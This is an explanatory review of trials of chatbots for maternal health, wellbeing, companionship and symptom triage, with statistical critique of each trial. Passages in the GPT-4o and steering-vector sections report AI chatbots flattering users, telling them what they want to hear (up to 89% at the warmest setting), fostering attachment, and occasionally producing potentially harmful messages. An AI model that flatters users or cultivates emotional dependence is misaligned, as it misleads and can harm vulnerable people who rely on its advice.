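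Two other strengths of the trial are that 82% of the women answered the six-month survey and that the researchers declared no financial ties to the app's maker.

### Symptoms or only positive measures

Both apps reduced loneliness by a similar amount, with effect sizes of about 0.2, but only Mindsurf reduced depression and anxiety. This doesn't show that Mindsurf is the better app, because the trials differed in other ways. The Mexican women started with more symptoms, so they had more room to improve, and their trial was four times as large, so it could detect smaller effects. They also had access for longer and used the app more. The students' reported use adds up to between half an hour and two hours over six weeks, compared with three to four hours in total for the average woman given Mindsurf.

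Results within the Mexican trial suggest that differences in starting symptoms explain part of the contrast. Relative to the comparison group, depression scores fell by 1.09 points among women with mild distress and 2.57 points among those with moderate distress, but by only 1.39 points among those with severe distress. Even the women with mild distress had been selected for having symptoms, whereas the students had not.

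Neither trial shows that a chatbot prevents mental illness. The student trial was too short and did not count new cases, and the Mexican trial mainly measured relief from distress that women already had. A larger Flourish trial, *Study of Student Flourishing*, has a target of 2,500 students. It compares using the app alone, using it with a friend, and receiving ordinary college resources and links to Mental Health America, a charity. If the three groups are equal in size, the trial could detect effects as small as about 0.14. Flourish Science sponsors the trial, which was due to finish in April 2026, but no results have been published yet.

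## Rosie: a year of access to a chatbot for new mothers

Rosie is a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy, babies and mothers' health. Researchers at the University of Maryland built it for women from ethnic minorities in the United States, who are more likely than white women to suffer serious complications of pregnancy and birth. In autumn 2026, they reported in *JAMA Network Open* on a trial that gave 400 pregnant women and new mothers either access to Rosie or a monthly children's book. The trial lasted 12 months, twice as long as the Mindsurf trial. At the end, the two groups had almost the same levels of anxiety and depression.

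### How Rosie produced its answers

Users type a question and get an answer with a link to its source. The app also has a forum, a list of common questions, videos on tasks such as swaddling, and daily tips matched to the due date or the baby's age. *Designing Rosie the Chatbot with and for Pregnant and New Mothers* (Norell, Channell Doig and colleagues, 2026) describes six focus groups held with 30 women to plan the app. Some said that searching online had made them more anxious, and first-time mothers in particular struggled to judge which problems needed a doctor.

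The first version of Rosie answered questions with existing text instead of generating its own. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* (Nguyen, Aparicio and colleagues, 2024) describes this version, which the team tested in a small pilot in early 2023. The program searched about 73,000 passages from 60 sources, such as government agencies and hospitals, and displayed the one that best matched the question. The team had also written 350 questions and answers by hand.

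By May 2025, when a second pilot began in Spanish, an LLM was writing the replies. According to *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026), the program first retrieved 20 passages and kept the ten most relevant. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model that the team ran on a university server, then wrote an answer based on them. If a message contained a word suggesting a crisis, such as self-harm or bleeding, the program skipped the LLM, displayed a fixed safety message and alerted staff.

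It is less clear which version of Rosie the 400 women in the main trial used. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes Rosie as generative but does not name the model. Recruitment began in October 2023, nine months before Meta released Llama 3.1, so the first participants can't have started with that model. *AI With an Impact*, an article from the university's computing institute, UMIACS, describes computer scientists optimising the question-answering software while the app was in clinical trials. Rosie therefore probably changed during the study, and some women may have received stored passages for part of their year and LLM-written answers for the rest. This makes the trial weaker evidence about current LLMs than its publication date suggests.

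### Results after 12 months

The participants lived in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Almost half were Black, a fifth were Asian and 16% were Hispanic or Latino. Their average age was 32.6, and half already had a baby when they joined (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). They did not need to have symptoms to join. The researchers paid women in the Rosie group 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45.

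The table compares the Rosie group with the book group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.20 means the outcome was 20% more common in the Rosie group.

| Outcome at 12 months | Rosie compared with books | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.10 points higher | −0.77 to 0.96 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.23 points lower | −1.05 to 0.59 |
| Moderate to severe anxiety | Ratio 1.06 | 0.61 to 1.83 |
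| Moderate to severe depression | Ratio 1.28 | 0.70 to 2.36 |
| Emergency department visits | Ratio 1.20 | 0.83 to 1.74 |
| Postpartum check-ups | Ratio 0.96 | 0.92 to 1.01 |
| Effective contraception | Ratio 1.13 | 0.96 to 1.32 |
| Sleep | 0.04 hours longer | −0.23 to 0.31 |

The first two intervals are narrow enough to make a large average benefit very unlikely. The largest benefit within the depression interval is 1.05 points, which is smaller than Mindsurf's advantage over no access after six months (1.54 points) and Kai's advantage over a waiting list after 12 weeks (1.99 points).

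The width of the interval also gives a rough effect size. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error for depression was (0.59 + 1.05) ÷ 3.92, or 0.42 points. If about 200 women in each group answered the final survey, the standard deviation was:

0.42 ÷ √(1/200 + 1/200) = 4.2 points

Dividing by 4.2 gives an estimated effect size of 0.05. At the favourable end of the interval it is 0.25, which is still small.

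The trial provides much less evidence about the minority of women who were depressed or very anxious, because even a large benefit for them would barely have changed the average. The ratios for moderate to severe symptoms are too imprecise to show whether these women benefited. For depression, the interval includes both a 30% reduction in the number of women affected and more than a doubling.

Rosie did not clearly affect the use of health services either. The very narrow interval for postpartum check-ups implies that more than 90% of women in each group attended one, so Rosie could have raised attendance only slightly.

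Among women who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group reported 40% more complications of pregnancy (ratio 1.40, interval 1.02 to 1.92). This difference did not appear when the researchers analysed all the surveys together over time. They suggested that Rosie might have made women more aware of symptoms or more likely to report them, or that the groups had differed from the start. The difference could also be due to chance. With nine comparisons and no real effects, the probability of at least one "significant" result is about 37% if the outcomes are independent. Medical records would show whether the complications themselves were more common.

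### Registered and published outcomes

The published primary outcomes were anxiety and depression, but the researchers had registered depression, the number of emergency room visits and attendance at well-baby visits (routine check-ups for infants), according to Syfrah (2023), a website that copies public trial registrations. The registration still listed these three outcomes in spring 2026, after follow-up had ended. The publication reported emergency visits as a secondary outcome.

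The researchers can't have switched outcomes to promote a favourable result, because neither of the published primary outcomes favoured Rosie. A more serious problem is that Gallagher's account omits the result for well-baby visits. Rosie sent reminders about these visits, so an effect was more plausible there than on mood. In the Spanish pilot, the typical woman in the Rosie group had taken her baby to 52% of the recommended visits, compared with 94% in the book group. Only 22 women supplied these figures and the difference was not significant, but it is a good reason to want the larger trial's result.

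### Why the pilots looked more promising

Both pilots also compared Rosie with a monthly children's book over three months. Nguyen and colleagues enrolled 31 women and analysed data from 29, and the Spanish pilot randomised 30. The table shows average changes in scores, with p-values in brackets.

| | Rosie | Books | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot: depression (PHQ-9) | −3.66 (0.008) | −2.77 (0.07) | −0.89 (0.62) |
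| Spanish pilot: anxiety (GAD-7) | −2.00 (0.02) | −1.46 (0.11) | −0.54 (0.65) |
| Spanish pilot: stress (0 to 40) | −12.20 (0.003) | −4.62 (0.30) | −7.58 (0.18) |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant (last column). These results therefore don't show that Rosie worked better than the books, even though the improvement in every row was significant with Rosie and not with books.

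The p-value of 0.008 is evidence only that depression scores fell among the women who had Rosie. Scores also fell in the book group, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that depressive symptoms tend to peak around birth and ease as the baby gets older. Scores fell 0.89 points more in the Rosie group than in the book group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6 points in Rosie's favour to 2.8 points in favour of the books.

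The book group's p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, partly because only 13 women in the group had a final score. With 30 women and the same average and spread, the p-value would have been about 0.005, and one could have concluded by the same reasoning that the books relieved depression.

Two equally effective treatments can easily produce this pattern. Suppose women in both groups improve by the same amount because time passes, and each group has a 50% chance of showing a significant fall. A quarter of trials would show a significant fall only in the first group and another quarter only in the second, so half would wrongly suggest that one treatment worked better. A test of the difference between the groups would make that mistake only about 5% of the time.

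Nguyen and colleagues reported no difference between groups and said their pilot was too small to detect one. They still called the results promising and wrote of their findings on "reduction in maternal depression". Norell and colleagues, reporting on the Spanish pilot, warned against attributing the improvements to Rosie. The pilots were useful for testing the app and planning the larger trial, in which Rosie's estimated advantage on depression scores shrank to 0.23 points.

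### Why Rosie may have made so little difference

Most of the women had few symptoms to relieve. At the start of the main trial, half scored 3 or lower on the PHQ-9 and half scored 2 or lower on the GAD-7. Mild symptoms start at 5 on both scales. Norell and colleagues describe an earlier online course for pregnant women that did not prevent postpartum depression overall but helped those at highest risk. The Therabot trial, by contrast, recruited people with substantial symptoms and gave them a chatbot designed to provide therapy.

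Rosie's purpose may also matter. Its designers hoped that quick, reliable answers would reduce worry, but they did not intend it to provide psychotherapy. *Practical Guidance for the Development of Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot* (Mane, Channell Doig and colleagues, 2023) cited a review which found that chatbots for new parents could offer emotional support and reduce anxiety. An answer about a rash might calm a mother for an evening without changing how anxious she feels over two weeks, which is what the GAD-7 measures. A test of her knowledge, or of whether she could tell when to call a doctor, would have matched Rosie's purpose more closely.

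These two explanations are hard to separate. In *New digital therapy prevents anxiety increasing during pregnancy and after birth*, Morrow (2026) reports a British trial in which a self-led digital therapy reduced anxiety in pregnant women. That trial selected women with undiagnosed anxiety and gave them therapy, so either the selection or the therapy could account for the better result.

Low use is a weaker explanation, though the published figures don't rule it out. In the Rosie group, 98.4% of women asked at least one question, but that includes anyone who asked only one all year, and the payments may have prompted some of them. In the Spanish pilot, which also paid for questions, the typical woman asked 27 in three months, most of them in the early weeks. The app's quality may also have been a problem. In the first pilot, 12 of 15 users were dissatisfied with some answers and eight said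 the app had crashed. The team later added many more sources, and users in the Spanish pilot gave four or five stars to 92% of the answers they rated.

Women in the main trial who used Rosie more slept half an hour longer but scored 1.63 points higher on the GAD-7 anxiety scale. Anxious women may have asked more questions, or Rosie's answers may have made them more anxious. The randomised comparison favours the first explanation. If heavy use had raised anxiety by 1.63 points in half of the Rosie group, the group's average should have been about 0.8 points higher than the book group's. It was only 0.10 points higher, although the confidence interval just extends to 0.8.

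The researchers also suggested that the control group's books and optional contact with staff might have narrowed the gap. All of the mothers asked in the first pilot said they would recommend the book club. But to hide a 2-point benefit from Rosie, the books would have had to lower depression scores by nearly 2 points themselves, which is hard to believe when half of the women started at 3 or below. Access to ChatGPT may have mattered more, since anyone in the control group could have asked it the same questions throughout the trial.

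## General-purpose chatbots and everyday wellbeing

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their lives use a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT, not a health app like Rosie. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. They used general-purpose assistants by far the most.

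Trials of general-purpose chatbots have mostly compared one kind of conversation with another, and have found differences in wellbeing close to zero. People say they act on the advice, and a friendlier chatbot makes them more attached to it. The widely reported link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation, because people chose how much to chat.

### One conversation with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In July 2025, 2,302 UK adults each spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used LLMs. The researchers recruited members of the public, rather than patients, through Prolific, the website that also supplied volunteers for the Limbic trial, and chose a sample that broadly matched the UK census.

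Participants first chose a topic (health, career or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups of about 256 people. In eight of the groups, GPT-4o gave advice on the chosen topic, with a setup that varied in three ways. It received either detailed safety instructions, based partly on CBT and goal-setting, or minimal ones. It had to give either specific, actionable advice or general advice. It also either had or lacked personal information about the participant, such as age, questionnaire scores and the answers to the 16 questions.

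Each of the three features has two options, which makes eight combinations, so researchers can test all three features at once on the same people. To judge personalisation, for example, they can compare the four groups that had it with the four that did not, about 1,000 people in each half.

The ninth group talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest, and the chatbot's only special instruction was to keep to that subject. Everyone knew they were talking to an LLM, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 95% of the participants answered a follow-up survey, and dropout did not appear to differ between groups. Two of the researchers have ties to the company Limbic, but the trial did not test its product.

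### How many people followed the advice

At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, because the chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies (about 0.4 per exchange). Discussing a personal problem instead of a hobby therefore raised the share by 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). The headline figure of 75% also includes people's general readiness to say they took a suggestion.

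Nobody checked what participants had done. "Following advice" could mean anything from going to bed earlier to applying for a new job, and some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted that answer. A breakdown by topic gives 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. These figures cannot average 75.6%, so the two analyses must have counted people differently.

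Personalisation raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers assigned personalisation at random, so the increase can be attributed to it, though the uncertainty interval for the increase runs from almost zero to 8 percentage points. Instructing the chatbot to be safer or more specific made no clear difference.

Luettgau and colleagues are most concerned that people did not become more selective when the stakes were higher. A language model rated how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse the main piece of advice in each transcript was. More than 60% of people followed even the advice it rated as high-stakes. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% did so, the lowest rate of any severity level.

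These figures show that people take the advice seriously, but not that they trust it too much. For example, someone with a serious health worry is right to follow GPT-4o's advice to see a doctor. To show that people are too trusting, researchers would have to give them both good and bad advice and see whether they can tell the difference, and it would be hard to justify giving people bad advice about real problems.

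Younger people, religious believers, experienced chatbot users and people who found the advice surprising were more likely to follow it. In a later exploratory analysis, people whom the chatbot had flattered more were also more likely to follow it. The researchers did not control any of these factors. People partly steer the conversation themselves, so someone eager for approval might both draw out more flattery and be more willing to agree.

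### Wellbeing after the conversation

Participants completed ten questionnaires before the conversation, just after it and at follow-up. The questionnaires covered depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, mood, and satisfaction with work and social life. The researchers combined the answers into one wellbeing score, on which a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. In the table, higher numbers mean better wellbeing for the group named first. The brackets give the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

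| Difference in change in wellbeing | Just after | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups assigned at random** | | |
| All advice minus hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice minus hobbies | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| **Groups formed by people's own choices** | | |
| Followed advice minus did not, advice groups | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
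| Followed advice minus did not, hobby group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by follow-up. The paper's abstract says that receiving advice temporarily reduced wellbeing, while its discussion section describes a temporary lift from talking about hobbies. Either effect could explain the initial difference.

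The follow-up result is unusually precise. Most of the trials described so far could not rule out effects of 0.2 or more, but this one leaves room for an advantage of only 0.04 for advice over hobbies. The size of the sample is part of the reason. The other part is that people's scores hardly moved, with a correlation of at least 0.89 between any two measurements. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the change is then at most:

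√(2 × (1 − 0.89)) = 0.47

With 256 people in the hobby group and 2,046 in the advice groups, the standard error of the difference is:

0.47 × √(1/256 + 1/2,046) = 0.031

That gives an interval of about 0.06 on either side of the estimate, close to the published interval. Dividing by the spread of the changes instead would make each difference about twice as large, but still very small.

Personalised advice left people 0.05 better off at follow-up than non-personalised advice (0.01 to 0.08), but no better off than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues therefore suggest that personalisation made up for a small harm from dwelling on problems. This is plausible, though a benefit of 0.05 is too small for anyone to notice.

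### What a comparison with another chat can show

The trial compared discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o to discussing a hobby with it, so it can't show whether talking to GPT-4o is better than not talking to it.

If any friendly 20-minute conversation raised wellbeing by 0.2, both groups would gain 0.2 and the difference between them would be zero. The difference would also be zero if the conversations did nothing, or if they harmed both groups equally. Researchers could tell these cases apart by adding a group without a chatbot, but as in any waiting-list trial, that comparison would not show why the chatbot helped.

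Comparing a chatbot with another activity falls in between. For example, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatting with the companion app Replika to playing a game. The game also takes up screen time but doesn't involve conversation.

The hobby group resembles a digital sham treatment, because it used the same model and interface for the same 20 minutes but without the advice that was supposed to help. This design is good for testing whether advice itself helps, but it makes the trial hard to compare with those that used a waiting list. The GPT-4o result does not contradict the ChatMind trial, in which ChatGPT lowered depression scores compared with no chatbot at all.

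According to the paper's full title, following personal advice from AI "does not improve" people's wellbeing. The evidence is that average wellbeing in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level by follow-up. But every group had a conversation, so the trial can't show what wellbeing would have been without one. A lasting change was also not very likely, since the participants were mostly healthy and had only one short conversation.

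### Why followers may have felt better anyway

People who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, and they rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better. These differences do not by themselves show that the advice worked for those who took it.

The best reason for doubt is that people in the hobby group who followed suggestions about hobbies improved by at least as much, with their ratings rising by the same one point. Either following almost any suggestion is good for people, or people who follow suggestions were going to improve more anyway. Motivation or an already improving mood could explain the link between following suggestions and improving, as it could among the heavier users of Kai.

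The randomised groups can't settle the matter. If following advice did raise wellbeing by 0.11, the advice groups should have benefited from having 16 percentage points more followers, but only by:

0.16 × 0.11 = 0.02

A difference this small would be undetectable with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Researchers could test the idea better by giving everyone the same conversation and then sending reminders to a randomly chosen half. If the reminders led many more people to act on the advice, any effect of acting on it should show up as a difference between the two halves.

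### Harmful messages and worsening symptoms

The researchers had a second model check each of GPT-4o's messages before participants saw it. They had trained this checker on about 6,300 replies that clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors had rated for harm. When the checker flagged a message, the program discarded it and GPT-4o wrote another.

The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of what GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (just under 1%) would have seen at least one such message. Safety instructions did not reduce the number, which suggests that developers cannot rely on them alone.

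The true rate could be higher, because the review covered only messages that the checker had flagged. The experts who supplied the training ratings often disagreed about what was harmful. Their agreement was between 0.11 and 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After the researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples, the checker sorted safe from harmful replies correctly 96% of the time. Clear-cut cases are easier to sort, so the checker may be less accurate on borderline ones.

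Averages can hide a few people who get much worse, so the researchers also counted how many people worsened. They used two-question versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, each scored from 0 to 6, and counted people as worse if they had crossed the threshold of 3 or their score had risen by at least 2 points. In every condition, including the hobby group, about 6% to 8% had worsened.

Some of this is ordinary fluctuation, since a person can cross the threshold by changing one answer by one step. The similar rates are evidence against a large harm from advice, but the hobby group had only about 240 people at follow-up, so the difference is uncertain by roughly 3.4 percentage points either way. The trial could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 10%.

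Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that their trial provides almost no evidence about the cases that have caused the most alarm, in which vulnerable people talked to a chatbot for weeks or months before a crisis. They tested one short conversation, with a filter that ordinary users of GPT-4o did not have.

### Loneliness and dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any topic the person liked. At the end they measured loneliness, time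 spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (addiction-like) use.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that participants were less lonely on average after the study, especially with the engaging voice, but that long daily use could reinforce problems such as socialising less. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of the assigned voice or type of conversation on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, whichever group they were in.

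Only the first of these findings comes from random assignment. It is good evidence against large effects of voice and topic over four weeks, but it does not rule out small ones. With about 327 people in each of three groups, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.22 from final scores alone, and somewhat smaller effects after adjusting for starting scores.

The average fall in loneliness is weak evidence for any benefit, because everyone had a chatbot and loneliness might have eased without one.

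The finding about heavy use attracted the most attention. Fortune (2025) opened its report by saying that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier", but later quoted the researchers' more careful statement that use "correlated with" loneliness. It also covered a second study, in which OpenAI and MIT analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. That study was observational, so its size does not help to separate cause from effect.

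Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot and more time to do it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes much of this problem but not all of it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might chat more in the third and feel lonelier in the fourth, and adjusting for their loneliness at the start wouldn't account for that. Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot and felt drawn to it were more dependent on it, but this finding has a similar problem. Trust may lead to dependence, or people who come to depend on a chatbot may trust it more.

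Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. A few extra minutes seem unlikely to do much damage to someone's social life, so the reverse explanation is more likely. But the trial also included hardly anyone like the people who spend hours a day with a chatbot, so it can't show what happens to them.

### Chatbots made to act like friends

The UK AI Security Institute then ran two trials with the University of Oxford in which the researchers controlled how friendly the chatbot was. In the first, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers also controlled how often they used it. In the second, 1,506 others had a single session and, about a month later, answered questions again.

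The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available Meta model, and the researchers changed its manner from the inside. As an LLM processes text, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 examples of friend-like and tool-like replies to find a direction in these numbers, called a steering vector, that separates the two. While the model wrote, the program added a multiple of the vector to its activations:

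new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The chatbot's manner depended on λ, which was set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 1 the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user. At −1 it was formal and distant. Written instructions could have produced similar differences, but a participant could have undone them by asking a cold chatbot to act like a close friend. In simulations of such requests, instructed models changed by around 4 points on a 10-point scale of friendliness, and models steered with λ changed by less than 0.25.

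The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The table shows results from the four-week trial. "Warm" combines the two settings above zero, and "cold" combines the two below it. The first five rows are in points on 0-to-100 scales, and the last is in standard deviations.

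| | Warm minus cold | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.40 | 0.55 (not significant) |
| How helpful it was | 0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.34 | 3.52 |
| Relying on it | 2.71 | 8.61 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship | 5.83 | 7.50 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |

Warmth made people like the chatbot more and feel closer to it, but had no measurable effect on their emotional health. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was also not measurably affected (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). The intervals are again narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects. People with the warm versions felt slightly better right after each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the weeks. Memory of earlier conversations made no difference to either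 kind of health.

The appeal of the warm versions also faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Each week, people became sadder about the conversations being over, slightly more so with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

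Attachment was strongest at the moderate setting of 0.5. At 1, people seem to have found the chatbot too friendly. By the researchers' estimate, a typical model released in 2025 sat at about 0.3, and models have been getting friendlier each year. In separate tests over a slightly wider range of settings, the model's tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear also rose, from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, so users may have become attached partly because the model agreed with them.

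### Whether the attachment amounts to dependence

To look for dependence, the researchers grouped people by whether their ratings rose or fell over the month. They counted the 23% who came to like the chatbot less but felt sadder about the conversations ending as showing signs of dependency. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When the warm chatbot discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics, the difference was one more person for every 11.

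The researchers call these figures the "number needed to harm", the usual medical term, but the people counted had not come to any measured harm. A slight drift in two ratings was enough for someone to be counted. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when everyone knew they were about to lose the chatbot, so it may show that they would miss it rather than that they were unable to give it up.

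One test measured behaviour rather than ratings. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish at once or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot. Those who stayed spent extra time for no extra pay. After four weeks, 44% stayed. The share who stayed did not differ significantly overall between warm and cold chatbots, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

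People were more likely to say goodbye after a month than after a single session. The published odds ratio of 2.02 implies a rate of about 28% after one session, so the paper's phrase "twice as likely" overstates the difference in probability. Although the two trials drew on the same pool of volunteers, participants were not randomly assigned between them, and those willing to sign up for a month of daily conversations may already have been fonder of chatbots.

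The same weakness affects the claim in the paper's abstract that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit. Everyone in the four-week trial used the chatbot, so the claim depends on comparing them with the single-session group. People who discussed their emotions for four weeks did no better than that group (0.01 standard deviations, interval −0.04 to 0.07), while those who discussed politics did slightly better (0.09). The published interval for the second figure, 0.08 to 0.25, lies almost entirely above the estimate, so one of them is probably wrong.

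Random assignment supports the finding that a month of emotional conversations left people slightly worse off than a month of political ones. Similarly, people in the GPT-4o trial felt a little worse just after discussing a problem than after discussing a hobby. Talking about their troubles every weekday may keep them on people's minds. However, both differences are below 0.1, and neither trial used a chatbot designed to help people with their problems. Therabot and Kai, which were designed for that, did better than waiting lists.

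People given a warm version of the chatbot also saw it as more of a friend. On a 100-point scale from tool to friend, they placed it 14 points closer to friend than people given a cold version did, though users on average still saw it as more of a tool. They were also slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, but this difference did not appear after a single session.

### Chatbots, strangers and loneliness over a year

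Lonely people can also talk to other people, and *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options in 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students texted a chatbot called Sam, texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, or wrote a short journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to give steady support based on research into relationships, but texting it did not bring the same benefits as texting another student.

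Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, describes Sam as an AI chatbot, but that label does not establish how much of its replies a language model wrote. The result may also have less to do with the quality of the conversation than with what can follow from it, since a fellow student can become a friend or at least a familiar face on campus. With about 100 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more, so it could have missed a small benefit of Sam over the journal. Flourish and Mindsurf, which combine a chatbot with other activities, each reduced loneliness by about 0.2 compared with no app.

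Studies that follow people for a year, without random assignment, have found more worrying patterns. Hedrih (2026) describes one such study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonelier people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and people who did so tended to become lonelier. Measuring loneliness and chatbot use repeatedly helps to establish which came first, but it can't rule out a third cause, such as an illness or a move to a new city, that increases both over several months.

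*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this by estimating how likely each person was to return, but the adjustment works only if its assumptions about the missing people are right. Users who had made friends and lost interest in the service may have been especially unlikely to reply, as may those who were doing worst.

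If companion chatbots crowd out human company, the effect could well take many months to appear, and four-week trials would miss it. The Rosie trial ran for a year, so a trial of that length is practical. But assigning people to use an artificial companion for a year would be harder to defend now that researchers suspect such companions are harmful. A more acceptable design would be to recruit heavy users who already want to cut down, offer a random half of them help, and measure whether that half spends more time with other people than the rest do.

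## Chatbots for judging symptoms and deciding where to seek care

People also bring physical symptoms to chatbots. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Someone with a sudden pain wants to know what is causing it and also whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or wait, a decision health professionals call triage. Researchers can mark a triage decision right or wrong within minutes, so these trials are much quicker to run than trials of therapy chatbots.

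In the two main trials, LLMs did not help people choose the right level of care. German adults chose correctly about as often after reading ChatGPT's advice as before. British adults who talked to an LLM did no better than those who used a search engine or any other source they liked.

### ChatGPT and a symptom checker in Germany

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, randomly assigned 600 adults in Germany to see advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app that is not an LLM chatbot. Ada asks the user a series of questions and then lists possible conditions, with an estimate of how many people with those symptoms have each one.

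The researchers recruited participants through Prolific over three days in March 2024. The participants' average age was 31, and none worked in medicine. Each read one of 27 vignettes, which came from real patients who had written down their symptoms while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and looking after the problem at home, then chose again after reading the advice. The task took about four minutes and paid €0.53, with another €0.06 for a correct final decision.

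In this trial, the researchers pasted each vignette into ChatGPT beforehand, with a standard prompt asking how urgent the problem was. Participants saw only the answer and did not chat with it themselves. For Ada, three members of the team entered the symptoms independently and used the result that most of them got. The trial therefore tested what people do with advice, but not whether they can describe their symptoms well enough to get good advice.

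The table shows the percentage of people who chose correctly.

| Correct level of care | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 90.9 |
| Doctor's appointment | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Care at home | 13.1 | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| All cases | 53.2 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 54.2 |

After seeing the advice, people randomised to Ada were right 10.3 percentage points more often than those randomised to ChatGPT (95% confidence interval roughly 2.5 to 18 points). The rise from 53.2% to 64.5% within the Ada group is weaker evidence on its own, because people might have improved simply by thinking about the case a second time. But a second attempt probably doesn't explain the rise, since the ChatGPT group also had one and did not improve.

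Ada alone was right about 19 of the 27 vignettes (70%), so the people who saw its results improved about two-thirds as much as they could have by copying its answers.

Nearly all of that gain came from minor complaints. The percentages imply that about 122 people in each group had a case suitable for care at home. The number who recognised this rose from 16 to 45 with Ada but fell from 20 to 10 with ChatGPT. That fall cancelled out small gains on the more serious cases, so ChatGPT's total stayed flat even though its users shifted towards choosing more urgent care.

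Before they saw any advice, most participants sent the patient to a doctor in almost every vignette. Someone who always chose a doctor's appointment would have been right about 52% of the time, almost as often as the participants were.

Missing an emergency is a worse mistake than making an unnecessary appointment, because it can kill rather than just waste time. After reading ChatGPT's advice, 20 of the 22 people with an emergency vignette chose emergency care, up from 15. That increase may be worth some unnecessary appointments, but 22 people are too few to be confident about it, and neither tool produced a statistically significant increase.

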